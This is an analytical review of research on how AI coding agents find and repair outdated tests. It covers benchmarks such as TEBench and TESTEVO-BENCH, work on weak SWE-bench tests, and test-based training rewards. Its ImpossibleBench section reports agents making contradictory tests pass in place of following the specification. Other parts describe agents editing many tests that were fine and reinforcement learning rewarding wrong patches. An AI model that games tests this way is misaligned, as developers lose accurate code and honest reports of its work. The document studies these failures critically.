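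Both results are impressive for a model that hasn't run anything. However, ReAccept's data comes from the SITAR, CHOSEN and CEPROT collections, and Chi and colleagues found that some of the production and test changes paired in it were unrelated. The scores also combine breaking and stale tests. When a renamed method breaks every test that calls it, the problem is easy to spot by reading, so a model could score well on such cases and still miss most stale tests.

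Wang and colleagues trained CEPROT on labels taken from edits, which count some passing tests as outdated, but it seems to have found hardly any such tests. Its recall was 74% when only broken tests counted as outdated and 60% when all edited tests did. If 17% of the edited tests were passing ones, as in the full data, a tool that found 74% of the broken tests and none of the passing ones would have a recall of about 61%. This is only an estimate, since the share of passing tests in the evaluation data may have differed.

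### A few outdated tests among thousands

In ReAccept's trial, 23% of the tests were outdated. In a real project, the share after any one commit is far smaller, so false alarms are a much bigger problem.

Take a project with 2,000 tests, of which a commit has made 4 outdated, and suppose that a tool reads them all with the error rates from ReAccept's counts. It flags 95.4% of the outdated tests and 3.1% of the others:

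- correct flags: 4 × 0.954 ≈ 4
- false flags: 1,996 × 0.031 ≈ 62

Only about 4 of the 66 flags are correct, so the precision is about 6%, compared with 90% in the trial. The tool is as accurate as it was in the trial, and a flag still multiplies the odds that a test is outdated by 0.954/0.031, or about 31. This makes a flag far more informative than a passing run. But the odds start at 1 to 499, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 16.

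The higher figures in ReAccept's results table imply a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. At that rate, there would be about 27 false flags, and 12% of all flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.2%, or one false alarm per 500 tests.

The calculation probably understates precision in one respect. All of ReAccept's pairs matched a test with related production code, so the tests it wrongly flagged were fairly hard cases. Most of the 2,000 tests would have nothing to do with the commit. A model should rarely flag a test for printing addresses because of a change to delivery charges, and an agent could first filter out such tests with a simple program. If that left 100 tests, including all 4 outdated ones, the same error rates would give about 4 correct flags and 3 false ones, a precision of 56%.

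Shang and colleagues tried a program that selects every test that calls a changed method or class and whose file imports a changed class. It found 66% of the affected tests, with a precision of only 2%. If a model with ReAccept's error rates then read the selected tests, precision would rise to about 39%, but the program would already have missed a third of the affected tests.

False flags are riskier with a coding agent than with a human tester, because the agent edits the tests it flags. *Exploring the Integration of Large Language Models in Industrial Test Maintenance Processes* (2024) argues that even a wrong suggestion may help a tester who is updating a suite. That may well be true for a list of seven tests, but it is harder to defend for a list of 66 with 4 correct entries. An agent that flagged those 66 tests could end up rewriting 62 that were fine.

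## Benchmark trials of coding agents

Shang and colleagues built the TEBench benchmark (May 2026) to measure how well coding agents find outdated tests in a whole repository. ReAccept, by contrast, didn't have to search for the tests it judged.

### How TEBench chooses its commits

The researchers began with the 17 Java projects in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs often used in testing research. Fourteen of the projects use the build tool Maven, and those 14 have 67,670 commits in their histories. A first filter kept the 6,169 commits that dated from 2016 or later (2019 for some projects), touched both production code and tests, and changed the body of at least one method.

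Next, they built each commit and ran its tests with a coverage tool. They dropped commits that didn't build and commits whose test edits they couldn't link to the production change, which left 561. Finally, they removed merge commits, duplicates, and commits with fewer than 5 or more than 200 changed lines of test code. The remaining 314 commits come from 10 projects, and two thirds of the commits are from commons-compress, commons-lang and jsoup. In the median commit, the developer changed 34 lines of production code and three test methods.

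The developer changed tests in all of these commits. TEBench therefore can't show how often an agent edits tests after a commit that needed no test changes, although such commits are common.

Each task has three versions of the project. The first is the project before the developer's commit. The second, which the agent receives, has the new production code and the old tests. The third is the finished commit, which serves as the answer key. The agent may read the project's history and commit messages only up to that commit.

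### What the prompt asked for

Every agent received the same prompt: the production code was up to date, tests might not be, and the agent should find outdated tests and make them "reflect current source behavior". The agent could edit tests and build settings but not production code. It could therefore assume that the test was wrong whenever a test and the code disagreed.

The prompt also suggested that the agent read the code change and the related tests, run the tests, check the coverage of the changed code, make small edits, and run everything again. It warned that passing tests were "insufficient if changed production behavior is still weakly tested".

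The agent was to stop when the relevant tests passed and covered the changed code adequately. It could also stop if the only remaining failures were unrelated to the commit, or if another run gave it nothing new to act on. A suite with a stale test can meet the main stopping condition, because the stale test passes and coverage may be adequate.

### How many outdated tests the agents found

Shang and colleagues tried three agents with six models, in seven combinations. All figures are percentages from May 2026.

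| Agent and model | Overall F1 | Breaking F1 | Missing F1 | Stale F1 | Stale recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 37.4 | 43.6 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 49.3 | 60.6 | 53.9 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| OpenCode, Kimi-K2.5 | 48.5 | 60.7 | 52.6 | 35.8 | 40.4 |
| OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.3 | 58.8 | 51.2 | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.5 | 48.2 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
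| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.1 | 59.6 | 54.1 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 50.0 | 33.4 | 41.8 |
| Average | 48.1 | 59.9 | 52.9 | 35.8 | 42.2 |

The best and worst overall scores differ by fewer than four points, and every combination of agent and model did best on breaking tests and worst on stale ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same in two agents. Shang and colleagues conclude that performance is limited by the difficulty of the task, not by any particular agent or model.

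That may be right, but the seven combinations also shared a prompt and an answer key. If some of the developers' edits were matters of taste, even an excellent agent would disagree with them fairly often, and every agent's score would fall by a similar amount. It would help to know whether all seven missed the same tests.

The scores also cover only models that were current in early 2026, and the benchmark's public repository listed only these seven combinations in May. Developers have released much stronger models since. The six models tested had roughly similar ability and got similar scores, so the results give little indication of how a considerably better model would do.

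All seven combinations edited too many tests, and each had recall 9 to 18 points higher than precision. The problem was worst on the 81 commits in which the developer had changed a single test method. On those commits, the agents edited about 3.6 methods on average, and only 13.6% of their edits matched the developer's, compared with 53.2% on commits with four or more changed methods. The agents seem to have made a similar number of edits regardless of how many were needed.

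The simple program that flags every test that directly calls the changed code had higher recall than any agent, at 66.1%. But its precision was 2.0%, and it wrongly flagged more than 39,000 tests, about 124 per commit, which is too many for a developer to review.

The program's recall on stale tests was 59.1%, while the agents averaged 42.2%. So the agents left alone many stale tests that call the changed code directly and that a plain text search should find. The program still missed about a third of all affected tests. Shang and colleagues attribute these misses to less direct connections, such as a test that reaches the changed method through two others.

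### How well the agents repaired tests

TEBench also scores the edits themselves, on three things. Executability (E) is 0 if the tests don't compile, 0.5 if they compile but some fail, and 1 if all pass. Coverage overlap is the share of the lines (L) and branches (B) reached by the developer's tests that the agent's tests reach too, counting only the production methods that the commit changed. Similarity (S) compares the wording of the two sets of test edits. It is the number of code tokens (names, symbols and values) that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. The formula is

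update score = E × (0.3L + 0.3B + 0.4S)

When the developer's edits left coverage unchanged, the score is just E × S.

If all the tests pass, the agent's tests reach 90% of the developer's lines and 80% of the branches, and half of the tokens match, the score is 1 × (0.27 + 0.24 + 0.20), or 71%. The actual averages ranged from 63.6% for OpenCode with Kimi-K2.5 to 72.3% for Codex CLI. The agents nearly always produced tests that ran and passed (executability was between 87.7% and 99.2%), but these often looked quite different from the developer's (similarity was only about 50%).

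The average update score was 72.7% for breaking tests, 65.0% for stale tests and 60.7% for missing tests. The gap between finding and updating tests was widest on the 33 commits in which only stale tests needed work. The agents' F1 for finding tests there was 33.1%, while their update score was 78.4%. Shang and colleagues infer that stale tests are hard to find but easy to fix once found.

This is plausible. The jsoup developer repaired `unwrap()` by comparing the formatted output directly, which doesn't take much skill. But the update score covers all 33 commits, including any in which the agent never touched the right test. An agent that makes no edits has an executability of 1, because the stale tests pass. If the old suite already reaches 90% of the developer's lines and 80% of the branches, that agent scores 51%.

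An agent that does nothing scores at most 60%, so an average of 78.4% means that the agents' edits resembled the developers'. But two tests of the same class tend to call the same methods and use the same assertions, so an edit to the wrong test can share much of its wording with an edit to the right one. A fairer way to measure repair would be to give the agent a stale test, tell it that the test is out of date, and ask for a better one.

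### What the scores for each type measure

TEBench counts a false positive when an agent edits a test that the developer left alone, but it isn't obvious which type the error should count against. Such a test normally passes on the new production code, since it is part of the finished commit. An agent that edits it has wrongly treated a passing test as outdated, so the natural choice would be to count the error against stale tests only.

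That can't be what happened, because precision on breaking tests would then be close to 100%, and it was about 53%. Some of these errors must also have counted against breaking tests, perhaps because the calculation counted every surplus edit in a commit against each type present in that commit. Shang and colleagues don't state a rule for this when they describe the metrics. The precision and F1 figures for each type depend on the rule, so they are less informative than they look.

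The recall figures are also odd, because Codex CLI hardly ever left a broken test unrepaired, yet its 69.4% recall on breaking tests suggests that it left about three in ten of them broken. TEBench runs every test that the developer edited, whether or not the agent touched it, and a single failure lowers a commit's executability to 50% or less. Codex CLI's executability averaged 98.5% on commits with breaking tests, so at most 3% of those commits can have ended with a failure.

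A few things could explain the difference between the two numbers. An agent might repair a failing test by editing a helper method that the test calls, which wouldn't count as editing the test. Compile errors may also matter, because one test file that doesn't compile in a Maven project stops all the tests in its module from running. An optional edit elsewhere in the module could then be labelled as the repair of a breaking test. The breaking score may also include some stale tests from the same commits. Whatever the reason, the agents handled actual failures far better than an F1 of 60% suggests, and the true gap between breaking and stale tests is probably wider than the table shows.

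When a commit has only one type of outdated test, all errors can be assigned to that type. The average F1 was 62.0% on the 58 commits with only breaking tests and 33.1% on the 33 with only stale tests.

### The run-fail-fix loop

On the jsoup commit, Codex CLI repaired the three failing tests but left the stale `unwrap()` unchanged. It began by reading the code change and looking for related tests, as the prompt had suggested.

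Codex CLI also wrote a new test, although no failing test required one. The new test checks an inline element after ordinary text but not after a blank space, the case that caused the original bug. Codex CLI stopped once every test passed and coverage was adequate.

Shang and colleagues argue that stopping on this condition "structurally prevents" an agent from detecting stale tests. However, the condition came from their own prompt, which Codex CLI followed. They warned in the prompt that passing the tests wasn't enough, but the only further check they required was coverage. They didn't ask the agent to compare each related test's assertions with the purpose of the change, and they asked for minimal edits. An agent with a different stopping rule might have kept looking.

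The study used the same prompt for every agent to make the comparison fair, and it acknowledges that tuning the prompt for each agent could raise the scores. Using one prompt is a sensible way to rank agents, but the resulting scores are weaker evidence of what agents can't do.

### Whether the loop rules out stale tests

In their summary of the results, Shang and colleagues go further and write that the loop "structurally cannot address stale or missing tests". This is true by definition for a hypothetical agent that acts only on failures, but it doesn't describe the agents they tested.

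The agents' average F1 for missing tests was 52.9%, and the developer had also added tests to about 64% of the files where the agents added them. The scoring is lenient, but an agent that acted only on failures would never have written a new test.

The 33 commits with only stale tests are the best evidence on those. No existing test broke in any of them, so there was no failure to follow. An F1 of 33.1% puts a floor under recall, because even with perfect precision, recall would have to be at least

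0.331 / (2 − 0.331) ≈ 20%

If precision were 30%, which is closer to the agents' usual level on stale tests, recall would be about 37%. So the agents found at least a fifth of the stale tests, and probably more than a third, without any test failing.

It is harder to tell how the agents found the outdated tests. They may have recognised that a test no longer checked the intended behaviour, or they may have edited several tests near the changed code and happened to include the right one. The second explanation is a real possibility because the agents made so many surplus edits.

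Luck alone doesn't explain the agents' results. The F1 formula treats precision and recall alike, so their precision on these commits was also at least 20%, compared with 1.6% for the simple dependency program on stale tests. If the agents had picked at random from the tests that call the changed code, they would have done about as badly as the program. Something in the tests' names or contents must have guided them, though not necessarily an understanding of what each test was for. An agent that changes the test most similar in name to the changed method would probably beat the program easily, but nobody has run that comparison on TEBench.

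Coverage reports may also have guided the agents. TEBench's filter discarded commits whose test edits changed neither test results nor coverage. In a commit with only stale tests, the results don't change, so the developer's edits must have changed coverage. An agent that saw an uncovered line in the report could have extended an existing test to reach it, and TEBench would count this as finding a stale test. The agent would then be responding to execution feedback, though not to a failure.

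The agents did slightly worse on the 24 commits with breaking and stale tests, with an F1 of 29.8%. They should have done better when a commit had both if they found stale tests mainly by editing the neighbours of failing ones. F1 was 34.8% on the 105 commits with stale and missing tests, but 64.8% on the 45 commits with all three types.

Shang and colleagues suggest that the missing tests provided signals that made up for the stale ones. It is hard to see how, since a missing test doesn't produce a failure either, and missing tests helped little in the 105 commits without breaking tests. Commits with all three types may have more tests to change, and F1 was generally higher when there were more, rising from 22.7% when the developer had changed one test method to 53.2% with four or more.

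The records of what the agents did on the 33 commits could settle much of this. A written note from an agent on what was out of date about a test, made before any edit, would be good evidence of reasoning. Shang and colleagues describe only the jsoup run in detail, in which the stale test went unnoticed. Another option is to repeat the trial without letting the agents run anything.

In July 2026, Liu, Mohammadiha and Gay tested MAST, a system that never runs a test, in *An Exploration of Agentic Information Fusion for Test Maintenance Prediction*. A language model first summarises the code change and decides whether any tests need attention. If so, MAST makes three lists of candidates: tests whose written summaries resemble the summary of the change, tests that share words with the changed code, and tests that call that code directly. A model merges the lists, and another model call compares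 each candidate's code with the change and drops the candidates that don't seem relevant.

On 430 commits from 21 Java repositories at the telecommunications company Ericsson, MAST had a precision of 62.1%, a recall of 61.3% and an F1 of 61.7%. For a typical commit, it flagged four tests correctly and two wrongly, and missed two. Without the final check, recall was higher, at 77.8%, but precision was much lower, at 35.5%.

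These scores are higher than those of TEBench's agents, but the task was easier in several ways. Average suite size ranged from 2 to 118 tests across the repositories, Liu and colleagues removed by hand any commits with superficial or unrelated test edits, and MAST didn't have to propose new tests. The researchers also didn't separate tests that broke from tests that still passed, so MAST may have found mostly tests that a run would have exposed anyway. The trial does show that a system can find, by reading alone, most of the tests that developers changed.

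Liu and colleagues also included 152 commits in which the developer changed production code but left the tests alone, a kind of commit that TEBench lacks. MAST flagged fewer than one test per commit on these, while a simpler version that relied only on comparing summaries flagged between four and five. An agent that makes three or four edits for almost any commit would do badly on such a trial.

### When the benchmark names the tests

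TESTEVO-BENCH (July 2026), by Wang and colleagues, tells agents which tests to update or write, so they don't have to search for them. For an update task, the prompt lists the test file, the test methods to update and the production methods that changed. For a new test, it gives the file and the name of the method to write, which can be a strong hint. An agent told to write `testHasEval` after a change to `hasEval()` doesn't have to work out what needs testing.

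None of the 509 update tasks involves stale tests, and another 746 tasks call for new tests. An updated test counts as a success if it passes on the new code, but a new test must also fail on the old code.

| Agent | Model | Updates: success | New tests: success | New tests that also pass on the old code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.5% | 19.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 77.5% | 19.9% |
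| SWE-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 68.6% | 19.2% |
| SWE-Agent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.6% | 66.1% | 17.4% |

SWE-Agent, an open-source agent from academic researchers, scored lower mostly because it sometimes produced either no test or an edit the benchmark couldn't apply. The models date from the first half of 2026, as in TEBench.

TESTEVO-BENCH's 74.6% and TEBench's 35.8% measure different things on different tests, so they don't show that agents repair tests about twice as well as they find stale ones. TESTEVO-BENCH shows that agents can usually repair a failing test that someone points out to them. It contains no stale tests, so it doesn't show whether those are easy to fix once found.

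The standard for an update is also low. Wang and colleagues say that an agent should make the test pass without weakening its assertions, but they count any passing test as a success, so an agent could succeed by deleting every assertion. Loosening an assertion isn't always a mistake, though. When the bxbot developers added a date and time to the status text, they replaced an exact comparison with a check of how the text begins, because the time is different on every run. The updated test would accept a wrong date.

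The agents showed little sign of habitually weakening tests. Their updated tests killed about 45% of the mutants, compared with 46 to 48% for the developers' versions of the same tests, and coverage was within about a percentage point. The mutation figures cover only about half of the test methods, because the tool produced no usable mutants for the rest.

Most of the unsuccessful updates failed on the new code, which happened in about 24% of cases for both Gemini CLI and Claude Code. This is surprising because the agents could run the tests themselves, and TEBench's agents seldom left failing tests. Wang and colleagues run each test method on its own in a fresh Java process, so a test that depends on an earlier one could pass for the agent but fail in the evaluation, which may explain some of the difference.

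Some agents' results depended on the spending limit, which was normally $3 per task. When Wang and colleagues counted every task that had cost more than $1 as a failure, Claude Code's success on updates fell from 86.1% to 54.8%, while Gemini CLI's barely moved, from 86.6% to 85.8%. (These figures are higher than those in the table because they count test methods, not tasks.) An agent that also had to search a project for stale tests would have to pay for the search from the same budget.

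### New tests that don't detect the change

The last column of the table is more closely related to stale tests because, like the old `unwrap()`, these new tests pass whether or not the change is there. The range of 17 to 20% makes SWE-Agent look slightly better than it was, because it produced fewer usable tests. Among new tests that passed on the new code, about one in five also passed on the old code, whichever agent and model wrote them.

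The prompt had instead asked for each new test to pass on the current code and fail on the old production code, and it warned the agents not to assert only unchanged behaviour. An agent with access to the old version could check this by temporarily restoring it and running the new test. The test should then fail, so an agent that works only towards passing tests has no reason to try this.

The agents' passing tests still killed 55 to 57% of the mutants in the changed code, slightly more than the developers' tests did. But the agents succeeded less often on more recent commits. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on older code don't generalize well to newer code. The models may also have seen some of the older projects' tests during training, which would have raised the scores on older commits.

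Two papers from October 2026 suggest that weak tests are a wider problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that between 41% and 70% of generated tests ran the changed code but gave the same result on a faulty version of it as on the correct one. This share is much higher than in TESTEVO-BENCH, but TESTEVO-BENCH compares the code before and after a change. Distinguishing a faulty change from a correct one can be harder, since the faulty change may get most of the new behaviour right.

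In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents write a whole test suite for each of 165 applications. They work from detailed written specifications, so a weak suite can't be explained by the agent not being told what the software should do. A good suite passes on the correct program and fails on every mutant. Each mutant violates a requirement in a way that only one test in the reference suite catches, so a suite that doesn't test that requirement will miss the mutant. The six agents in the trial could implement specifications that they couldn't test well.

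## Controlled experiments on trusting test results

In a real commit, a developer often changes the code, the tests and the requirement together, so it is hard to tell which change an agent responded to. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one and hold the others fixed. They have edited programs to see whether a model's tests change to match, added tests to see whether accepted code still passes, and made tests contradict a written requirement to see which one agents follow.

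### New tests for altered programs

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) asked eight models to write tests for short Java and Python programs. They kept a program only if every test the model wrote for it passed. They then used 14 kinds of edit to produce 22,374 variants of the programs, and had the model write a new test suite for each variant. Each request went to a fresh session, so the model saw neither the original program nor its own earlier tests.

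Five kinds of edit changed the program's behaviour, usually in a single line, for example by turning a plus into a minus. The other nine, such as adding an empty `else` or renaming a variable, did not.

One of the programs reads a number n and then n strings, and prints how many different strings it found. The researchers shortened its loop so that it reads only n − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 then wrote a test that supplies ten different strings and expects the answer 10. The altered program never reads the tenth string, so it prints 9 and the test fails.

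| Version of the program | Tests that pass | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Tests per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 79.3% | 76.1% | 13.2 |
| Meaning changed | 66.5% | 67.4% | 60.6% | 13.9 |
| Harmless rewrite | 78.9% | 73.7% | 69.2% | 12.1 |

When the programs' behavior had changed, 23,977 of the new tests failed. The researchers reran these tests on the original programs, and 23,737 (99%) passed and also ran the altered code. They conclude that the models relied on patterns from their training data instead of working out what the given code did.

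Those failures came from 119,163 tests, so about 80% of the tests passed, well above the 66.5% in the table. The 66.5% is probably an average over programs, in which a short suite that failed completely counts as much as a long one that passed.

When a program's meaning changed, pass rates ranged from 82.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 40.7% for Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model. After rewrites that preserved the meaning, the rates for these two models were 90.9% and 55.9%. Performance on the original programs was a poor predictor of performance after a change in meaning. GPT-5.2 had the highest line coverage on the originals, but only 56.2% of its tests passed after the meaning changed. Because the models differed by up to 42 points, the average is a poor estimate for any one of them. All eight models date from early 2026 or earlier.

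A good objection to the main result is that the edited programs look buggy, so a model may have written tests for the program it thought was intended. Mutation tools make the same edits to imitate bugs, and a loop that stops one short of the number it was given looks like an off-by-one error. Another edit turned `total += x` into `total += total`, which hardly anyone would write on purpose. A programmer who read the string-counting program might well expect 10 and be pleased that the test had caught a bug. The 99% figure is consistent with this objection, because a model that inferred the intended program from the surrounding code would write the same test as one that had memorised the original.

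Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take the altered code for a "buggy" version. But their prompt asked for tests that pass and rely entirely on the code provided, so the expected value should have been 9. The models failed to follow the instructions, but 10 could still be a reasonable expectation. Without a written requirement, the code alone doesn't establish which value is correct, which is the oracle problem again.

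The harmless rewrites avoid this objection because they don't change the correct outputs. The drop to 78.9% still overstates the effect of rewriting, because the researchers had selected programs on which the model's first suite happened to be perfect. They tried Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,155 Python programs to find 100 of these. If the model had written a second suite for the same unedited programs, some of those tests would probably have failed too. Comparing the two kinds of edit with each other is fairer, and gives a gap of about 12 points. Some of the harmless rewrites added false comments or misleading names, which could confuse a human tester as well.

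The models in this study wrote tests from scratch, so the results provide little direct evidence about maintaining old ones. Only 29% of the tests for programs with changed meaning ran the same lines as a test in the original suite, and the researchers describe the rest of the original suite as discarded. But the models had never seen that suite. An agent working in a repository has the old tests. It usually also has the code change, which the researchers suggest showing to the model.

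A test that expects 10 fails immediately, and an agent in a run-fail-fix loop would probably change the expected value to 9. That is the right repair if the program was changed deliberately, but otherwise it hides a bug. The 80% of tests that passed are more relevant to stale tests, because some of them may pass on both versions of the program, and the pass rate counts those as successes.

### Wrong patches that pass

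SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark of real bug fixes from Python projects. An agent receives a repository and a description of a problem (an issue), and writes a patch, a set of code edits. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, including those from the pull request in which the project's developers fixed the bug. If the tests pass, the issue counts as resolved. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

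The tests that came with the fix are up to date, so if a wrong patch passes them, it is because they check too little.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (*UTBoost*, 2025) looked for such patches by having GPT-4o write extra tests. They ran these on the developers' own fix (the reference patch) and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the authors read the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

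In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test removed x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately, which passed that test. But when only x was missing a value, the columns ended up with different lengths and the function raised an error.

On SWE-bench Verified, the added tests exposed 92 wrong patches among the 584 that had passed on 26 tasks with weak tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches across Verified and a second subset. Some of these had failed the existing tests, but the benchmark recorded them as passes because the program that read the test logs misread some test names.

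Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively in *SWE-ABS* and found many more. They collected 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. Their added tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%).

GPT-5 wrote the tests in two stages. It first wrote tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and loosened any that seemed to require one particular implementation. A program then traced which nearby lines affect the patch or depend on it, and GPT-5 wrote more tests for any of those lines that no test had run.

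In the second stage, the model wrote variations on the reference patch that contained subtle faults but still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each variation behaved differently from the reference patch. If a faulty variation passed the improved tests, the model wrote a new test to catch it. If an equivalent variation failed, the model loosened the test responsible. The tests from the start of the process exposed weaknesses in 190 tasks. Covering more lines raised the total to 198, and the faulty variations raised it to 251.

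An agent's patch counted as wrong if it failed one of the resulting tests, so the results depend on those tests being fair. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the added tests demanded details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before counting 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers that number to 1,683, or about 15%. The share of wrong patches is therefore around 15 to 20%, provided the inspection caught the unfair tests.

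Some verdicts are debatable. In one Django task, agents had to change how the program passes a database password to another process. The reference patch first converts the password to text. Twenty-five agent patches passed without this conversion because the original test used only a text password, but they fail if the password is a number. This is a real bug if people put numeric passwords in their settings. However, the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the requirement to handle them seems to come from the developers' code.

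The correction lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Weak tests were also common in harder tasks. In a later summary of the work, Yu, Cao and colleagues report exposing them in 97 of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark on which the leading agents score far lower.

### Tests that contradict the specification

In the two previous experiments, nobody told the model or agent that a test might be wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and deliberately changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions, which they left alone. In one version, they altered a single expected value, for instance from 2 to 3. In the other, they added an assertion that contradicts an existing one, so no correct program can satisfy both.

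For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the original fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests. The agents could see the tests and were told to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with it. Any pass therefore means the agent put the test ahead of the specification.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory assertions, where the average over all the models was 38%. Rates were generally much lower on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with an altered value. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

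The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the short problems. GPT-5 passed 92% of the contradictory versions when instructed to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but only 1% when instructed to evaluate the tests critically and stop if one was flawed. It could evidently recognise the contradiction but had treated passing as the goal. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced its rate from 66% to 54%. Adding an option to end the task and ask for a person reduced the rate further, to 9%. The same option reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

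An altered test in this experiment resembles a breaking test whose correct replacement is written down. If the online shop documents its new threshold of 60 and updates the code, the old test at 50 fails. An agent can make it pass by correcting the test or by changing the threshold back to 50, which undoes the shop's decision. TEBench didn't let its agents edit production code, but agents in ordinary use are often allowed to.

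An agent faces no such pressure from a stale test. Even so, GPT-5's results suggest that explicitly telling an agent to question the tests can change what it does with them, though nobody has tried this on stale tests.

Scores also become hard to interpret when agents can see the tests, because a leaderboard would rank a 100% pass rate highest even though on these tasks it is the worst possible result. Hiding the tests brought those pass rates close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

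### Passing tests as a training reward

Developers of coding agents also use test results in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, hidden tests score each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), this reinforces incorrect behaviour when a wrong patch passes and penalises correct behaviour when a correct patch fails.

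In GRPO, a common training method, the weight of each attempt depends on how it compares with other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. If four pass, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. If one of the four passing patches is wrong, training reinforces it as strongly as the correct ones. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is about 2.6. A wrong patch therefore has the most influence when it is the only one to pass, which happens on tasks that are hard for the model. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

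Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built like SWE-bench. They had two families of models examine the tests and write alternative fixes that follow the issue. They counted it as an error when a reasonable alternative failed a test, for instance because the test called a private function that the issue never mentions. They found this error in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks. In their training sample, it affected 74% of the tasks that the model never solved and 20% of those that it sometimes solved. An unsolved task may therefore look difficult only because its tests are unfair.

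For the opposite error, they examined 1,854 distinct patches that had passed. They counted a patch as wrong only if two models classified it as incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26% were wrong and another 37% were undetermined. The rule is meant to be conservative, but when two authors checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, without knowing the verdicts, one judged only 10 incorrect and the other 12. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the 26% includes some false alarms.

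They then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on different sets of 512 tasks. Replacing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes raised its scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, obtained a similar result on a much smaller scale. Two copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same short Python problems, one with about three tests per problem and the other with about 105 different tests per problem. The smaller test suites inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But when both copies were scored on new problems using the larger kind of suite, the copy trained with more tests was ahead by only 0.2 points.

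An audit of the 2,821 attempts that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones found that about 48% were truly wrong. Much of the rest failed because of quirks in the strong tests. The share of wrongly rewarded attempts didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang therefore suggests that training selected errors the model already made and didn't teach it to exploit the tests. The experiment covered 400 training steps on very small models, so it can't rule out worse effects in longer runs or larger models.

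These two experiments don't establish that wrong passes are harmless in training. In the SWE-Gym experiment, three quarters of the known wrong patches still earned a reward after the tests were strengthened. The final scores also came from SWE-bench's own tests, which accept many wrong patches. If the stronger tests had taught the model to avoid such mistakes, those scores would have missed much of the improvement. Weak scoring tests can't explain the result of the smaller experiment, which used the stronger tests for its final scores.

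Rewards of this kind also don't encourage agents to maintain tests. The hidden tests determine the reward, so an agent that fixes the code but leaves a stale test in the repository gets the same reward as one that also updates the test. This training may contribute to agents' weakness on stale tests, but neither experiment measured that.

### Judging patches without running them

A verifier is any procedure that scores a patch, such as running tests. Researchers have also built verifiers that only read code, partly because setting up a working test environment for every project takes a lot of resources. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) states that these verifiers take fewer resources to run but can be less reliable and may respond to style instead of correctness.

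Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 two patches for the same issue and asked whether they would produce the same test results. The model could search the repository and read the tests but couldn't run them. It was right on 78% of 170 deliberately difficult pairs. Accuracy rose to 89% when the model had to fill in a template, stating what each patch does and tracing each test through the code before giving a conclusion. Using the template nearly tripled the number of steps.

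In one pair, both patches format a year as two digits, and one of them calls `format()`. Without the template, the model assumed this was Python's built-in function. With the template, the model searched for the definition and found that the file has its own `format()`, which expects a date and would crash on a number.

The researchers also compared 200 patches from a real agent, half passing and half failing, with the reference patches. With the template, the model predicted 93% of the test results correctly, compared with 87% without it and 73% for a simple measure of text similarity. The remaining errors came from incomplete tracing, guesses about what outside libraries do, and real differences that the model dismissed as irrelevant.

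In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that first writes questions about a patch, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break. Helper agents search the repository for answers, and the verifier then scores the patch. The researchers measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen wrong one (guessing gives 50%). The verifier reached 81% on patches from SWE-bench Verified and 72% on a second set in several programming languages. The best general-purpose models they tried reached 76% and 64%.

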